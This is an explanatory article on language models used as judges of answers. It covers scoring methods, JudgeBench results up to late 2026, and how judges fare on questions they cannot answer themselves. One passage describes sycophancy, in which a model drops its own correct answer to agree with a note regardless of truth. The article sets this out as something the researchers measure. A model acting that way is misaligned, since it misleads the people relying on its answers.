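# Can a language model judge which of two answers is correct, and recognise its own errors?

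## What does a model do when it judges an answer, and how is it scored?

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Since about 2023, developers have also used these models to grade text, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. A model used this way is called a judge, whether it marks a single answer or chooses between two. Judges make mistakes, and they sometimes grade their own answers.

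*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which GPT-4, a model OpenAI released that year, compared two answers to the question "How many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10?" Answer A gives 19 without showing any working. Answer B works through two cases and correctly reaches −15 < x < 5, but then counts 20 integers from −14 to 4. There are 19, so A is right. The researchers told GPT-4 to solve the problem independently before comparing the answers, but it reproduced B's working, including the miscount, and chose B. When they gave it the question alone, it got 19.

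Judges have improved a great deal since GPT-4. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists a score of 93.5% for the model Kimi-K3 on pairs from JudgeBench, a 2024 test designed to be hard for judges. But the integer problem is still a good example of how a judge reaches a verdict.

### From text prediction to verdict

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To judge two answers, the model generates text in the same way from a prompt that contains the question, both answers and an instruction to finish with "A" or "B". The letter it finishes with is its verdict.

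Anyone with access to the probabilities can read off more than the letter. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, have a model answer YES or NO to whether a solution is correct, and compute

p(YES) = P(YES tokens) / [P(YES tokens) + P(NO tokens)].

Suppose the various spellings of "yes" have a total probability of 0.60, those of "no" have 0.20, and irrelevant tokens have the rest. Then p(YES) is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The word "yes" alone doesn't show whether p(YES) is 0.51 or 0.99. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how useful this extra information is by comparing a judge's most probable mark with its average mark, weighted by probability. The average matched human preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because two answers often have the same most probable mark but hardly ever the same average.

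A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its verdict. Each token of it joins the text from which the model predicts the next one, so the model has somewhere to do the sum before it must commit to a letter. Judges differ enormously in how much room they get. In *SLMJury* (2026) a quick verdict has a budget of 10 tokens, enough for a single word, and a reasoned one has 8,192. (Some reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before every answer, cannot give the quick verdict at all. They use up the 10 tokens before reaching it.)

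The chain of thought also makes the probabilities a poor measure of doubt. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between two answers, its verdict distribution had an average standard deviation of 0.065 without a chain of thought and 0.002 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: the judge has already committed to a verdict in its reasoning, and the verdict token only repeats it. A reader can then learn very little from a probability of 0.99 on "B" about how close the decision was. The reasoning can also carry an error from an answer into the verdict, as it did with the miscounted integers.

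### Formats and uses

In a pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers and picks the better one, or the correct one. Some prompts allow a tie. Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred. In pointwise grading, the judge gives each answer its own score, or a verdict of correct or incorrect, so a hundred answers need only a hundred judgments. Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise grading can miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes.

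Either format can include a reference answer, which is assumed to be correct and which the judge can compare with the answers it is given. The judge's task is then closer to matching than to solving. The reference may come from an answer key, as in *SLMJury*, or from a stronger model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used references written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for much smaller judges. The judge can also write its own reference. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 answer ten mathematics questions without seeing the candidate answers, then put its answers into the judging prompt. They tested each question with the candidates in both orders, making 20 trials per prompt. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 trials with the plain prompt, 6 with a chain of thought and 3 with its own earlier answer as reference. Twenty trials is very few, but the result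 is consistent with the integer problem, where GPT-4 could find the answer 19 as long as it wasn't shown an answer of 20.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main uses of a judge's verdicts. Researchers rank models by judges' scores on benchmarks. Developers also use judges to provide rewards in training. The model writes several answers to a problem, the judge marks each 1 or 0, and training makes answers like those marked 1 more probable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes that this amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers. Finally, a system can generate many attempts at one question and keep one that the judge approves.

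### Why the tasks need checkable answers

To measure whether a judge is right, we need tasks whose correct answers can be verified without relying on a judge. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems with a known final answer, multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and programming exercises with tests that a program passes or fails.

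Much of the early research measured agreement with people rather than correctness. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the votes where neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. Agreement may well be the right measure for chat replies and travel blogs, where there is little to be correct about, but it is unreliable on hard questions. Tan and colleagues argue that human graders who lack time and specialist knowledge can end up favouring the answer that sounds more plausible or is longer. A judge that imitated them perfectly would do the same. The 85% agreement and the 14 failures in 20 were both reported for GPT-4 in the same paper, which suggests that a model can often agree with people and still misjudge which answers are correct.

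Answer keys and the checkers that apply them can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference answer. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 827 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice test. It disputed 11.2% of the keys, though this is itself one model's judgement. JudgeBench draws its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, so once judges score above 90%, some of their remaining "errors" could be errors in the key.

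The task must be checkable, and the pair must contain exactly one correct answer. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One answer gives $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 declared $295 correct and wrote "$100 + $90 + $90 = $295" to support it, but neither choice could have been right. If both answers are correct, no choice is wrong, and the judge's pick can only reflect style or something else unrelated to correctness.

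Chen and colleagues therefore compute judge accuracy only over pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is not. One answer in each pair is the judge's own, because they study self-preference, in which a judge chooses its own answer over another model's. Tan and colleagues avoid this complication by taking both answers from the same model. They draw many answers to each question, discard the questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one for each remaining question. Both answers then have much the same style, so style gives the judge little help in choosing between them.

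### Scoring 100 pairs

Judges have a position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because it comes first or second. Researchers therefore usually show each pair twice, with the answers swapped. Imagine a judge that never declares a tie and produces these results on 100 pairs:

| What the judge chooses across the two orders | Pairs | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer both times | 60 | 120 |
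| The wrong answer both times | 10 | 0 |
| Whichever answer comes first | 25 | 25 |
| Whichever answer comes second | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 150 of 200 |

The judge's accuracy, counted over single verdicts, is 150/200, or 75%. Its order-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, is 60%. The 15-point difference comes from the 30 pairs where the verdict flipped with the order, each of which adds one correct verdict to the first count and nothing to the second. Treating a flip as a tie worth half a point, in line with the scoring in Wang and colleagues, also gives 75%.

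The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. A judge that picks at random each time has an expected accuracy of 50% but an expected order-consistent accuracy of 25%, because it gets both orders right in only a quarter of the pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer also has 50% accuracy, but its order-consistent accuracy is zero. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, but it scores only about 50% on both measures if length is unrelated to correctness, so consistency is not evidence that a judge is right.

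JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, counts a pair as a failure if the judge's verdict flips when the answers are swapped, or if the judge declares a tie both times. One correct verdict and one tie count as a success. The paper compares the scores with a random baseline of 50%, but a judge that guesses afresh each time would score lower than that. PandaLM, a small judge from 2023, scored 13%, though flips and ties, rather than consistently wrong verdicts, could account for nearly all of the other 87%.

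### False positives

Pointwise grading needs different measures, because a judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A judge accepts 63 of the 70 correct answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Its false negative rate is 7/70, or 10%, and its false positive rate is 12/30, or 40%. Its overall accuracy is 81%, only 11 points higher than that of a judge that accepts every answer, which would have 70% accuracy and a false positive rate of 100%.

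The false positive rate also limits how much a judge can improve accuracy. In the example, the judge accepts 75 answers, of which 63 (84%) are correct. This share is called the judge's precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) shows that precision is roughly the highest accuracy a system can reach by generating answers until the judge accepts one. Here, such a system could improve from 70% to about 84%. More attempts would not raise its accuracy further, because the judge would keep accepting some wrong answers.

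For training, Gupta and Joshi combine the two rates into J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate. If the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, J is the fraction of the reward signal that remains despite those errors. A judge that accepts answers at random has a J of zero, whatever its acceptance rate. They cite a language model that had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% when checking answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems, so its J was about 0.5. A rule-based checker on the same problem set had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4%.

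### Three ways to meet one's own error

Everything so far applies to answers from any author. When a model judges its own answer, how it encounters its mistake makes a large difference.

In self-verification, a model receives a question and its own finished answer, and is asked to judge the answer correct or incorrect. This is pointwise grading in which the same model writes and judges the answer, so the false positive rate is the share of its own wrong answers that it judges correct.

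Sometimes nobody asks the model to judge its answer, and it just continues writing. It then predicts its next words from text that includes the error, and to correct it, the model has to break off and change course. Taking back an answer it has just given is called a retraction. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, both families of reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases are a sign that a model is checking its work, but they don't show whether it caught an error.

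In the remaining situation, the model reads a different answer from a user, another model or a note in the prompt, and may give up its own, which is called a concession. Ni tested this on Qwen3.5-27B with multiple-choice questions. Given a one-sentence note naming the correct option, the model corrected 80% of its wrong first answers when the prompt left those answers out, but only 23% when the prompt included its wrong reasoning and answer before the note.

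A model may concede to a correct note without finding any error in its answer. The concession could be sycophancy, which is agreeing under pressure regardless of the truth. A model that adopted every suggestion would correct all of its mistakes in such a test, but it would also abandon every correct answer. Ni therefore also measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a wrong note, and keeps this rate separate from how often it corrects a wrong answer after a correct note.

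## How often does a judge pick the correct one of two answers?

By late 2026, the best judges chose the correct answer in about 94% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a 2024 test made up of hard pairs. GPT-4o, a leading model when the test came out, chose correctly in 57%. Both figures are for pairs of fairly short answers, exactly one of which is correct. They also depend on how researchers make the pairs and count the verdicts.

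### How JudgeBench is built

Tan and colleagues took their questions from existing tests that come with an answer key or a program for checking answers.

| Domain | Pairs | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | MMLU-Pro: college-level exam questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each |
| Reasoning | 98 | LiveBench: logic problems, such as working out from clues who lives in which house |
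| Mathematics | 56 | LiveBench: problems from competitions such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad |
| Coding | 42 | LiveCodeBench: problems from programming contests |

GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong, and an automatic checker marked them. The checker failed some answers only because of formatting errors, so a judge could have spotted the "wrong" answer by its format. To prevent this, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini extract and check each solution, and they dropped any answer where the two checks disagreed.

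The idea is that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Taking both answers from one model evens out the style and keeps the errors subtle, since a much weaker model's mistakes might be easy to spot.

In one pair, the answers calculate the capacity of a noisy channel whose output power may not exceed 2 and whose noise power is 1. The capacity in bits is ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S is the signal power and N is the noise power. One answer uses 2 as the signal power and gets ½ log₂ 3, about 0.79 bits. The correct answer is ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits, because the output includes the noise, which leaves only 1 for the signal. Both answers use the right formula and do the arithmetic correctly, so to choose between them a judge has to notice that the limit of 2 applies to the signal and noise together.

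The method makes the pairs especially hard for the model that wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues made another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), so Claude's pairs are probably harder in general.

### Scores up to early 2025

JudgeBench shows a judge each pair of answers in both orders and counts the pair as a failure if the verdict changes. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when asked only for a verdict and 56.6% when it had to write its own solution first. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 47.1% and the small Claude 3 Haiku 33.1%.

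Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as barely better than random guessing. That is a little harsh, since the strict rule requires a correct verdict in both orders, and random verdicts would score only about 25%. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both ordinary accuracy and the strict score for some later models. Llama-3.3-70B had an ordinary accuracy of 63.1%, but was right in both orders in only 46.9% of cases. So a judge with some ability can still score near 50% under the strict rule if it often contradicts itself.

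Reasoning models did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and o3-mini, released in early 2025, reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. It got all 42 coding pairs right but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs.

### Scores in 2026

Recent comparisons often also use RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. In RewardBench 2, the judge usually has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Many of its items have no single checkable answer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench as covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. RM-Bench uses nine pairs per question to test whether a judge notices a small error despite differences in style. The more elaborate answer is the worse one in "hard" pairs and the better one in "easy" pairs.

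The newest results come from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), which tested general models alongside 14 decision models. A decision model is trained to give a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. The table also draws on *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026). All scores are percentages, and a dash means the source gives no score.

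| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 (strict) | – | – | Tan and colleagues, 2024 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 80.9 (strict) | – | – | Tan and colleagues, 2025 version |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.8 | 81.1 | 89.8 | Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | 80.0 | 84.1 | 92.8 | Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026 |
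| GPT-6 | 93.1 | – | – | Li and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 70.1 | 76.2 | 80.7 | Subramanian, November 2026 |
| d1-ultra, decision model | 84.6 | 86.7 | 86.8 | Subramanian, November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | Subramanian, November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1 | 87.8 | – | Subramanian, November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 88.5 | – | Subramanian, November 2026 |

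Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026, appear to have no published scores on these three benchmarks.

Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, at the top of the table, could easily be equally good, because with 350 pairs a score near 94% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The weaknesses of earlier judges have mostly disappeared, with Opus 5.5 scoring between 92% and 98% across JudgeBench's four sources.

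Subramanian averages a judge's stated probabilities over the two answer orders and takes one verdict per pair, which is more lenient than the 2024 rule. This makes little difference for the strongest judges. Opus 5.5 changed its verdict with the order in 2.6% of pairs, so it would still score at least 92.1% under the 2024 rule. Haiku 5.5 changed its verdict in 29.3% of pairs, so its score of 70.1% could fall as low as 40.8%. The strongest judges have therefore improved since 2024, but a cheap current model without reasoning may be no better than GPT-4o was.

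### Specialised judges and general models

Many specialised judges are reward models, which developers have trained to give each answer a score r instead of writing text. The usual training method, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, set out, treats the difference between two scores as a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the model gives A a 73% chance of being better. Training on pairs with a known preference adjusts the model to give the preferred answers higher probabilities. Other specialised judges, called generative reward models, still write out a verdict, often after a chain of thought.

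In 2024, special training was no guarantee of a good judge. Most of the fine-tuned judges that Tan and colleagues tested scored below 41% on JudgeBench. The exceptions came from the developer Skywork, whose training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 40.9% to 53.4%. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model.)

In 2026, Qian and colleagues compared eight specialised judges with four general models, and the specialised judges still did not consistently do better. Skywork-Critic-70B scored 90.5% on RewardBench, the older and easier predecessor of RewardBench 2, but only 65.8% on JudgeBench. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model of the same size, scored 89.9% and 67.1% on these benchmarks, and beat Skywork-Critic-70B by more than ten points on RM-Bench. The researchers also trained their own specialised judge, with 14 billion parameters, on transcripts of several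 models discussing a verdict. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, higher than all twelve other models.

Models trained to judge look far better against a general model that has to answer without reasoning first. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) found that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-8B scored 76.4% on JudgeBench. Qwen3-32B, a general model four times its size, scored 61.5%, but it had no chain of thought and could use at most 64 tokens for its reply. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a trained 26-billion-parameter judge beat a 235-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench.

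Subramanian's comparison is the most useful because it includes the same general model with and without reasoning. On JudgeBench, the best decision model matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning and was 8.5 points behind GPT-5.6 with reasoning. When GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer for each question, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. So special training can make a small judge about as accurate as a large general model that doesn't reason, but on hard pairs the training doesn't seem to replace working out the answer.

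### Model size and reasoning length

Larger models are usually better judges, mainly on difficult pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists RM-Bench scores for one series of Skywork reward models, all built on the Qwen3 family:

| Parameters | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 billion | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% |
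| 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The smallest model is about as good as the largest on the easy pairs, where the better answer is also the more elaborate, but 15 points behind on the hard pairs, so a developer who tested only on easy pairs would conclude that model size hardly matters.

Larger models are not always more accurate judges, though. Chen, Jiang and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.8% on JudgeBench and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 67.1%. The larger model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, which may be part of the reason.

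Reasoning makes judges much more accurate, and Subramanian's tests show this most clearly in a small model. Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% on JudgeBench without reasoning and 84.0% with up to 4,000 tokens of it, level with GPT-5.6 answering immediately. With reasoning, its median time per verdict was 117 seconds on a laptop. In 63% of cases it hit the token limit and had to answer before it finished reasoning, but those verdicts were nearly as accurate as the rest (82.8% versus 86.0%).

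How much extra reasoning helps a judge depends on the type of question. In Tan and colleagues' tests, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 69.4% to 89.8% on the logic problems, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on the knowledge questions. This may be because the judge can work out a puzzle from its clues but can't deduce a fact it doesn't know.

Models that use more tokens do not reliably judge better. In *RankJudge* (2026), which ranks 21 judges of conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with about 1,700 tokens per comparison, while a group of mid-ranked judges used 7,000 to 10,000. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a higher reasoning setting helped the open model GPT-OSS-120B a great deal and Gemini hardly at all. That study graded single proofs rather than pairs, but it's another reason to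 test the setting on the specific judge being used.

A judge that is more accurate on fixed pairs of answers can also be worse for training other models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this with creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit users' votes between stories and used its preferences as the standard for accuracy. They then trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those preferences, some with a chain of thought and some without. The judges that used a chain of thought were more accurate at every size. But story-writing models trained with the other judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

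One possible explanation is that a judge's accuracy on human-written stories is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new kinds of story that a model learns to write during training. The result is limited because the two types of judge were also trained differently, and the standard was itself a model that gave verdicts without reasoning. Creative writing also has no correct answers, so the reversal may not hold for mathematics or code. Larger judges without reasoning did produce better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

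### Long answers

JudgeBench answers average 446 tokens, roughly a page. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, assembled 1,944 judging tasks with answers that average about 9,250 tokens. Most of them compare the judge's preferences with those of experts on research reports, scientific surveys and other long documents. With no reference or grading criteria to go on, GLM-5.1 agreed with the experts 61% of the time and GPT-5.2 46%. (Ties count as a separate outcome in some tasks, so 46% is not necessarily worse than guessing.)

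One of their six datasets does test correctness. The judge reads a worked solution, about 3,000 tokens long on average, and judges whether its final answer is right. GPT-5.2 was correct 70.9% of the time, and 82.3% when it had a reference answer. With a reference answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 59.8% to 89.2%. These scores are for judging single answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the JudgeBench scores, but they suggest that judges can have trouble following a long solution, and that they need to follow much less of it when they have a reference answer.

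Subramanian tested judges on long source material rather than long answers, using pairs where the question comes with 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of context. GPT-5.6 scored about 81% at every length. Kev-4B, a small decision model, scored 78% at 4,000 tokens and about 20 points lower at 8,000. A strong judge can evidently handle long text, so the low agreement on research reports may have more to do with what makes a report good than with its length.

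### Why the same judge gets different scores

A judge's accuracy depends on the pairs of answers it is tested on, so any accuracy figure needs to specify them. Nandakishore ran the same judges on several benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B scored 97.6% on RewardBench, 92.3% on RM-Bench and 76.4% on JudgeBench. Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, scored 86.8%, 72.6% and 61.5% on the same three benchmarks.

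Much of the difference comes from how hard the questions are and how close the two answers are. RewardBench includes pairs in which one program or mathematical solution is correct and the other contains an error. The best judges had reached 97% accuracy on these pairs by 2024, though Tan and colleagues suspect that some reward models were trained on them or on very similar ones. JudgeBench selects questions that the answering model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so the wrong answers tend to be plausible.

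A judge's score also depends on how many answers it must choose between. Nandakishore split the four-answer items of RewardBench 2 into pairs, and the Skywork model's score rose from 87.6% to 95.0%. On the original items, the model had to rate the best answer above all three others. If it had an independent 95% chance of getting each comparison right, it would get all three right 86% of the time, close to the measured 87.6%.

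Studies that report results on JudgeBench don't all use the same pairs. Qian and colleagues used 620, which is the number of GPT-4o and Claude pairs combined, while Subramanian's main results use only the 350 from GPT-4o. The four decision models that Subramanian tested on both sets scored 81% to 85% on GPT-4o's pairs and 74% to 78% on Claude's.

Finally, some labels are probably wrong. The knowledge pairs, 44% of the 350, inherit any errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key. Ni's review of that key raised objections to 11.2% of questions. If all the objections were right, the knowledge pairs had the same error rate, and each error reversed the correct verdict, about 5% of all JudgeBench labels would be wrong and a perfect judge would score around 95%. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. An error in the key may mean that both answers are wrong, and selecting questions that were answered inconsistently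 could make errors more or less common. But the best scores are now close enough to 95% that JudgeBench may no longer distinguish between the strongest judges.

### What an accuracy of 80% means

Taken literally, a judge with 80% accuracy on JudgeBench gets one verdict in five wrong on pairs that someone selected for their difficulty and that always contain one correct answer. Ordinary use differs on both counts. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, a system draws two independent answers, and a judge with accuracy a picks one. The chosen answer is correct with probability

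p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

The first term covers the cases where both answers are right, so either choice is correct. With a = 0.8 and p = 0.9, the chosen answer is correct 95.4% of the time, compared with 90% for a single answer. With p = 0.5, the figure is 65%, and even a perfect judge would reach only 75%, because both answers are wrong in a quarter of cases.

Some verdicts are more reliable than others. Li and colleagues found that on JudgeBench, GPT-6 was wrong in 2.0% of the verdicts to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. But these mistakes made up a quarter of all its errors on the benchmark, and a person who rechecked only the less confident verdicts would miss them.

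Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict helps less than it would if the verdicts were independent, because a judge that has misread an answer is likely to misread it again. With five independent verdicts, each with an 80% chance of being right, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Subramanian sent the same 50 JudgeBench pairs to five decision models twice. Four gave the same verdict every time, and the fifth did so for 96% of the pairs. Reasoning models vary more when they sample a new chain of thought, but they would probably still repeat an error caused by a missing fact.

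Errors can also add up when a system uses many comparisons to choose one answer. In a knockout among 16 answers, a single correct answer has to win four rounds. If errors are independent, a judge that is right in 80% of comparisons would pick it 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and a 95% judge would pick it 81% of the time. If half of the 16 answers are correct, the 80% judge would end with a correct one about 95% of the time, because other correct answers can remain after one is eliminated.

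The independence assumption overstates the judge's accuracy, however, because a wrong answer that looks convincing in one round will look convincing in the next. Subramanian tested how often a judge picks a correct answer from 16, of which slightly under half were correct on average. GPT-5.6 without reasoning, which has 84% accuracy on JudgeBench, picked a correct answer for only 74.4% of questions, compared with 91.2% with reasoning. The judge scored each answer separately, so this isn't an exact test of the knockout calculation, but the shortfall from that calculation is large.

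A judge's errors matter less when comparing two models over many questions, as long as the errors fall equally on both. Suppose that model A has the correct answer in 60% of the pairs where exactly one model is right. A judge that is right 80% of the time will choose A in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of them. A's lead is smaller, but over 1,000 pairs it would rarely disappear by chance.

Now suppose the judge is biased toward A's style, and is right 90% of the time when A is correct but only 70% when B is. If A is correct in 45% of the pairs, the judge's overall accuracy is 79%, but it chooses A in 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 57% of the pairs and ranks the worse model first. Judging more questions would not correct the ranking, because the new verdicts would have the same bias.

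## Can a judge grade a question it cannot answer itself?

A judge can sometimes check an answer it couldn't have produced. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku, for example, can still check a completed one by making sure that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. But language models have mostly been poor judges of questions they can't answer themselves, like a student marking an exam without an answer key. In the most direct test, which used models from 2024, their verdicts on questions they had failed were often not much better than guesses. Giving them a correct reference answer restored most of the lost accuracy.

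### When checking is easier than solving

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factoring as an example of "verification asymmetry", the idea that checking a solution is often easier than producing one.

A judge is most able to grade a question it cannot answer when the proposed answer contains everything needed to check it. For example, a judge can substitute a proposed root into an equation without knowing how to solve the equation. A bare fact can't be checked this way. If the question is who won the best goalkeeper award at the 2006 World Cup and the answer is "Gianluigi Buffon", the judge has to know who won. Worked solutions fall in between. A judge can find an arithmetic slip by redoing the calculation, but it can find a misreading of the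 question, like the one in JudgeBench's noisy-channel pair, only if it reads the question correctly itself.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence that a model can grade a question it cannot answer itself. Three models wrote solutions to very hard, open-ended mathematics problems, human annotators marked every step, and each model then checked its own solutions. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would get the same figure for both, so the gap means only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones. The paper suggests that a checker may not need to be as strong as the model it checks, but in this comparison each model checked only its own work.

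Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without reference answers. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On harder problems the judges accepted fewer of the correct answers, but there was no clear trend in how often they rejected wrong ones. The judges probably accepted fewer correct answers because a judge often tries to solve the problem itself, gets it wrong, and rejects the correct answer for differing from its own. Wrong answers from strong models were also harder to detect than those from weak models, which is a problem for using a weak judge to grade a strong model.

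### Judging questions the judge has failed

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) recorded whether each judge could answer a question, and then measured how well it graded other answers to the same question.

Financial professionals wrote 160 new questions, in 80 two-part conversations, along with reference answers. Each question took about an hour to write, clean and check. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from April 1, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to show the effect on the accounts at December 31. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so nine months cost $7,875, of which $4,875 is still unpaid. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the test by Zheng and colleagues.

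Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers received three human grades. The graders could see the reference answer and use outside resources other than chatbots, and had instructions to fail an answer if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. They used the rest to make 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

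Five of the six models then served as judges. They reasoned before each verdict, took a majority vote over five attempts, and saw each pair in both orders. They worked with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with the human one. The paper measures agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of verdicts on which judge and graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. A κ of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, a κ of 0.30 corresponds to 65% agreement and a κ of 0.83 to about 92%.

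| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Self-written reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
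| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly itself, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on those questions. Writing its own reference answer helped a judge only when it already knew the answer. GPT-4's own references had helped it in the early test by Zheng and colleagues, but it could solve those questions. When a judge can't solve a question, its reference is usually wrong, and the prompt tells the judge that the reference is always correct.

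Not knowing the answer was probably most of the problem, since the human reference brought GPT-4o from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it had failed. Those questions might also be harder to grade for other reasons. The pattern was similar when the judges graded single answers, with GPT-4o's κ on failed questions rising from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with the human one.

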